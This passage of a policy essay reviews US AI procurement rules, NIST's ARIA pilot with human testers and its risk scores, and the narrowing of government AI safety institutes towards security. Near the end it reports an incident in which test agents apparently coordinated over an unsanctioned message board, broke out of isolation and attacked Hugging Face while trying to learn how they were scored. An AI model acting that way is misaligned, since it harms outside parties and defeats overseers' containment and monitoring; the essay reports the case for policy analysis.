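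A large company can spread such costs over many sales, but a small one may decide not to bid. Agencies that survey the public themselves may also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and OMB encourages them to ask whether they do. The administration already considers purchasing too slow. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's lag in adopting AI. It would be sensible to limit full user studies to systems that can do serious harm.

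A more basic problem with asking the vendor is that if results depend on the setting, as Oduro and Kneese argue, a vendor's study for one customer may not apply to the next. Duke's sepsis tool worked because of what the nurses at Duke did. Another hospital could read an excellent evaluation from Duke and still not know whether its own nurses had time to do the same. The agency needs a study in its own offices with its own staff, which the vendor usually cannot complete before it wins the contract. A trial period before full deployment would meet that need better than a report attached to the bid.

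A required evaluation could also become a formality. The vendor would be paying for a study of its own product, and could choose easy tasks and friendly participants. A contracting officer with no training in social research might check only that the report existed. To prevent this, the agency could choose the participants and keep the tasks secret until the day of the test. But it would need someone who knows how to do that, so the procurement advice depends on the hiring advice.

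### What OMB requires of buyers

OMB set out its first detailed rules on buying AI four months after the brief, in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). The memo required agencies to decide how officials from civil rights, privacy, programme evaluation and other fields would take part in purchases. Of these officials, programme evaluators are probably the most likely to have trained in social research. Contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety had to comply by 1 December 2024. For other AI contracts, the memo applied only to invitations to bid from 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB rescinded it on 3 April.

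Their replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers invitations to bid from 30 September 2025. Agencies must test vendors' products as far as practicable, and should seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of actual use. Contracts must let agencies keep evaluating a product after they buy it, for example every quarter. An agency's independent evaluations must use data the agency has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to it. This protects well against a vendor who tunes a product to pass the test. However, a vendor could meet all these terms without observing anyone use the product.

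The companion memo on using AI is closer to what the brief recommends. It has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like civil rights, safety, or access to housing and government services. Before deploying such a system, the agency must complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but OMB does not require that reviewer to know anything about social research. An official must also sign to accept the risk. The agency writes the assessment, but should require the vendor to supply enough information for it.

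OMB has become slightly more accepting of qualitative evidence. The 2024 memo, which Oduro and Kneese quote in an endnote, told agencies to support a system's expected benefit with quantifiable measures, and to use qualitative analysis where they could not quantify it. The 2025 memo accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" without ranking them. An agency could therefore use a good interview study to justify a system, but it could also use weak evidence, such as a few favourable anecdotes.

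Public consultation is also largely up to the agency. It must give users and the public a way to submit feedback on high-impact AI, "where appropriate", and use the feedback in its decisions. OMB suggests methods including public hearings, watching people use the system, and a comment sheet headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". Observing claimants for a month would comply, but an agency might also comply by just putting a form on its website, which people who gave up on the service are unlikely to fill in.

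Agencies can also avoid some of the rules. A chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. Small, short pilots have to follow the minimum practices only where practicable. This exemption is unfortunate, because a pilot is a good time to observe users, while the agency can still abandon the system.

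Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* argues that the 2025 memos largely continue earlier policy. That seems fair for risk management, where agencies still have to test and monitor the systems most likely to harm people. They had until April 2026 to document these practices for high-impact systems, and must stop using any that do not comply. But the Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts. If an agency assesses them after signing the contract, the findings cannot affect its choice of vendor.

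### Getting officials to use the research

Oduro and colleagues argued in 2025 that getting research into AI governance takes relationships and not just "translation". If they are right, the brief's hiring advice looks stronger than its procurement advice. A social scientist on the staff can explain a finding to colleagues, learn what they can change, and raise the matter again six months later. An official who has to be persuaded by a vendor's report may never have met the people who wrote it. Relationships also end when people leave, so the government probably lost them as well as skills in the 2025 dismissals.

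Outside organisations can maintain some of these ties. Data & Society anchors the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 researchers, practitioners and federal, state and local officials. It matches officials with experts and responds to policy developments. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who co-wrote the 2025 article with Oduro, sits on its steering committee. She says the network gave her access to researchers that she had never had in more than ten years working in government and technology regulation. Her account is encouraging, but she helps run the network, and neither her praise nor its size shows that it has changed a policy.

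The collaborative works with governors' offices, legislators and state attorneys general, so it does not depend entirely on the federal government. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction, and found that the committees emphasised isolated risks while the researchers emphasised sociotechnical ones. It recommends closer ties between policy and research, and also clearer terminology, because officials and researchers can meet often and still mean different things by "risk".

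## Testing AI at government safety institutes

Designing a test is one way to settle what "risk" means. Oduro and Kneese's third recommendation is that all official standards and evaluations should include humanities and social science methods. To follow it, a government must decide which risks to measure, with which people, and in what setting.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, had already proposed a structure for such tests. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came from inside the industry. They divide safety evaluation into three layers:

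1. Capability tests examine the system by itself, including its outputs and training data.
2. Human interaction tests examine people using the system. They ask whether it does its job, whether it works better for some groups than for others, and whether it has side effects such as excessive trust.
3. Systemic impact studies examine what happens to a hospital, a labour market or the natural environment once people there use the system widely.

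The main example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot makes false statements, but whether people believe them depends on who is using the chatbot, what they are using it for, and whether the product labels its output clearly. The effect on public knowledge also depends on fact-checkers and other trusted sources. A chatbot whose users have stopped checking its answers might therefore do more harm than a less accurate one whose users still check.

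The medical-advice trial belongs in the second layer. Weidinger and colleagues place the study of Duke's sepsis tool in the third, because it examined how a hospital provides care.

They also collected the safety evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023, and found few in the second and third layers. Even popular subjects had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations they found of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and many looked at only a few traits, such as gender and skin colour. The survey was not comprehensive and is now three years old, so the proportions have probably changed.

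The third layer is the hardest to use when deciding whether to release a model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that social systems are noisy and that a system's direct effects may not be known until after deployment. Before then, an evaluator has to rely on forecasts or experience with similar technologies.

### NIST's pilot with human testers

NIST announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme covering the first two layers, on 28 May 2024. Oduro and Kneese had published their brief less than two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted the programme. Reva Schwartz, ARIA's first leader, said in the announcement that measuring laboratory performance was not enough, and that ARIA would also look at people using AI in ordinary conditions.

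ARIA was separate from the US AI Safety Institute, although NIST housed both. NIST's FAQ describes ARIA as an internal effort that would "inform" the institute's work, and NIST (2024) places it in the agency's AI Innovation Lab. ARIA's team was close to what Oduro and Kneese recommend. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists computer scientists alongside people with backgrounds in linguistics, psychology and "humanistic social science".

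Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application was a chatbot that attempted one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning a meal around someone's dietary needs, and planning a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. A chatbot that gives away an ending might also give away private or dangerous information, and one that ignores an allergy might handle other personal differences badly. The trip-planning task tested whether a chatbot confidently states falsehoods.

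NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, such as by tricking it into revealing a plot twist. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Seven trained annotators then assessed a total of 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

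Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. At each level of testing, the annotators' answers produce one score and the testers' answers another, and NIST averages the two. Model testing has no human tester, so it uses only the annotators' score. The overall score is the highest of the three levels:

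overall = max(*M*, (*A*<sub>r</sub> + *U*<sub>r</sub>)/2, (*A*<sub>f</sub> + *U*<sub>f</sub>)/2)

Here *M* is the model-testing score, *A* and *U* are the annotators' and users' scores, and the subscripts stand for red teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) published results for three of the applications:

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
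| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The travel planner's field-testing score of 2.36 is the average of 3.06 and 1.67. Its red-teaming score was higher, at 2.88, and is used as the overall result. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each application did a different task, so the table does not show that the meal planner is riskier than the travel planner.

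### What the scores can and cannot tell a regulator

The travel planner looks like the kind of case Oduro and Kneese had in mind, since its score rose from 0.72 in model testing to 2.36 when ordinary people used it. But the meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 2.80. Some of the change comes from the scoring, because field testing adds users' opinions and extra questions for annotators. Averaged over only the five questions annotators answered in both settings, the travel planner's score still rises from 0.72 to 2.13, and the meal planner's still falls from 6.30 to 2.84.

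Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators also found fewer faults in the field-testing dialogues than in the scripted ones. The script's eight prompts may simply have been harder. One was for a coeliac patient, and another asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few field testers would have requested. A hard script is still useful, because a coeliac patient needs a safe recipe even if the application serves everyone else well.

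The pilot is evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results, but not that field testing finds more problems. Even the differences are uncertain, because NIST had not yet worked out how to calculate margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that some of the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

The scores also depend on how answers are combined. For field testers' opinions, NIST used the median, the middle of the five answers. The TV guide's users rated it 5.00 on three questions, including helpfulness, but gave it 0.0, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. The median does not reflect that good result. Using the mean instead would lower the users' score from 5.00 to 3.33 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

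Averaging users' scores with annotators' scores creates a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer that its user finds helpful and convincing. The annotators' score goes up, the user's score goes down, and the average may look moderate, even though a user who trusts a wrong answer is in more danger than one who doubts it. NIST publishes both scores, so a careful reader can spot the difference. It also asked field testers whether they trusted the application and would act on its advice. Those answers could help identify overreliance, but the published scores don't use them.

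The pilot had other limits that NIST could fix with more money and time. The three scripts had only 16 prompts between them. Greenberg and colleagues used 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers, who would probably miss a rare problem. NIST also decided which questions counted towards the score after testing, which leaves more room for arbitrary choices than deciding beforehand. It plans to decide earlier in future.

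Annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In the first set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and said they could not determine the answer 111 times. NIST also reports a smaller set of "calibrated" judgements. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes calibration as a stage in which annotators receive feedback to make their work more consistent. Yes answers made up 29% of the first set, excluding the undecided cases, and 18% of the calibrated set. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the gap does not measure how much annotators disagreed, which a regulator would want to know before relying on the scores.

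The choice of tasks is harder to fix. Stand-in tasks let NIST test with the public without exposing anyone to dangerous material, and it can publish the results. But a chatbot's success in withholding the end of a television series is weak evidence that it would withhold instructions for making a poison, because developers may train it differently for the two. The testers also had artificial goals, which made the exercise unlike ethnographic fieldwork. Their instructions began "Suppose you want to", and NIST described the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

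The pilot also did not measure systemic impact. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) left broader effects, such as those on the workforce, for a possible later expansion. Schwartz told AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals, that NIST planned to expand the programme in spring 2025, but the next major publication was the pilot report in November 2025. In September 2026 NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A hospital or benefits agency could use the manual to run its own evaluation with its own users, which would suit a sociotechnical approach better than a central test. However, ARIA is not a certification programme (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*), so vendors face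 no penalty for ignoring it.

### New names and narrower remits

While NIST was developing ARIA, the institutes moved towards security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which similarly emphasizes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST says CAISI leads evaluations of "U.S. and adversary systems".

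The American body, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI". The new term covers the same products as the old one and does not mean that they all surpass human abilities.

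CAISSI is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Oduro and Kneese wanted the people affected by AI to have similar access to the government.

The administration also wanted to change NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Oduro and Kneese had quoted to show that the government already considered AI sociotechnical. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction did not include the word "sociotechnical", and NIST can study how people use a product without mentioning any of those three subjects. But removing references to misinformation would make it difficult to use the framework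 for Weidinger and colleagues' example, which follows misinformation from the model to the public. Discrimination in housing and lending, one of the brief's main concerns, may also be harder to raise.

CAISSI's recent work is mostly about dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre's recruitment has been less specific. In December 2025, it invited "AI experts" to help with seventeen tasks from the administration through federal jobs, guest research posts and work with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Social scientists could apply, but nothing in the invitation suggests that the centre was looking for them.

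One CAISSI project may need social research. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, for example in planning a biological attack. The direct way to measure it is to give some people the system and others only the internet, then compare their results on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Bean and colleagues used much the same design for medical advice. Testing only whether the model can answer questions would not show whether a novice could follow its answers.

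The British institute has gone further in this direction. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom worked there, published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK, they measured how far conversations changed participants' political views. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is large-scale social science about a security risk, so a narrower remit can still include the second layer.

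The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has followed the same trend in names and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

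Outsiders cannot check how the US government intends to test the most advanced models. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it or its metrics, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is easy to justify for a particular weapons test, but withholding the whole framework also prevents the public from finding out whether it includes any tests with users.

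### What should the institutes be for?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that only a sociotechnical approach to safety can limit the dangers of AI. The editorial is the best-known statement of the sociotechnical position. Weidinger and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson among the researchers who identified a gap in safety work that examines only a system's technical parts.

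The word "only" makes this a strong claim. It is plausible that no purely technical programme can deal with all the dangers, for the reasons the medical-advice trial illustrates, but much less plausible that technical work cannot reduce any of them. Repairing a flaw that lets strangers steal a model reduces the danger even if nobody has interviewed the model's users.

The case for concentrating on dangerous capabilities and security rests partly on the institutes having access that others lack. Developers may let the institutes test a model before its release, and the institutes can work with intelligence agencies. A university cannot easily test an unreleased model for its ability to design weapons. Since it can study a benefits chatbot, an institute with few staff might reasonably leave that work to others. Harm from a dangerous model is also harder to undo, because nobody can recall the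 model once copies have spread, while an agency can withdraw a bad chatbot.

Some harm also occurs before a system has any users to study. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Field testing with the public could not have prevented this, and an institute that spent its whole budget studying how people use chatbots could not have helped.

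A defender of Lazar and Nelson could reply that a laboratory is also a workplace, where people decided how to isolate the agents, who would watch them, and when somebody could stop the test. The NTSB examined similar decisions at Uber. The government's advice after the summer partly supports this reply. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, recommends technical controls and monitoring, but also preparing staff to respond and notifying the people affected.

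The reply shows that the security side needs experts on organisations, but not that they should come from anthropology rather than from safety engineering or cybersecurity, which have studied accidents and human error for decades. METR also needed people who understood the agents to work out how they reasoned and cooperated, so the technical work seems to come first for this kind of incident.

For products already in public use, the sociotechnical side has the better argument. The security side can reasonably say that a small institute should not do everything, but then another body has to do the rest. In the US, the obvious candidate is the part of NIST that runs ARIA. Its other recent work includes a new service that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should make it harder for developers to train for the test,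 but it still tests the model and not the people using it. ARIA is a better basis for the work a small institute leaves out, provided NIST can recruit far more than 19 field testers and persuade agencies to use the results.
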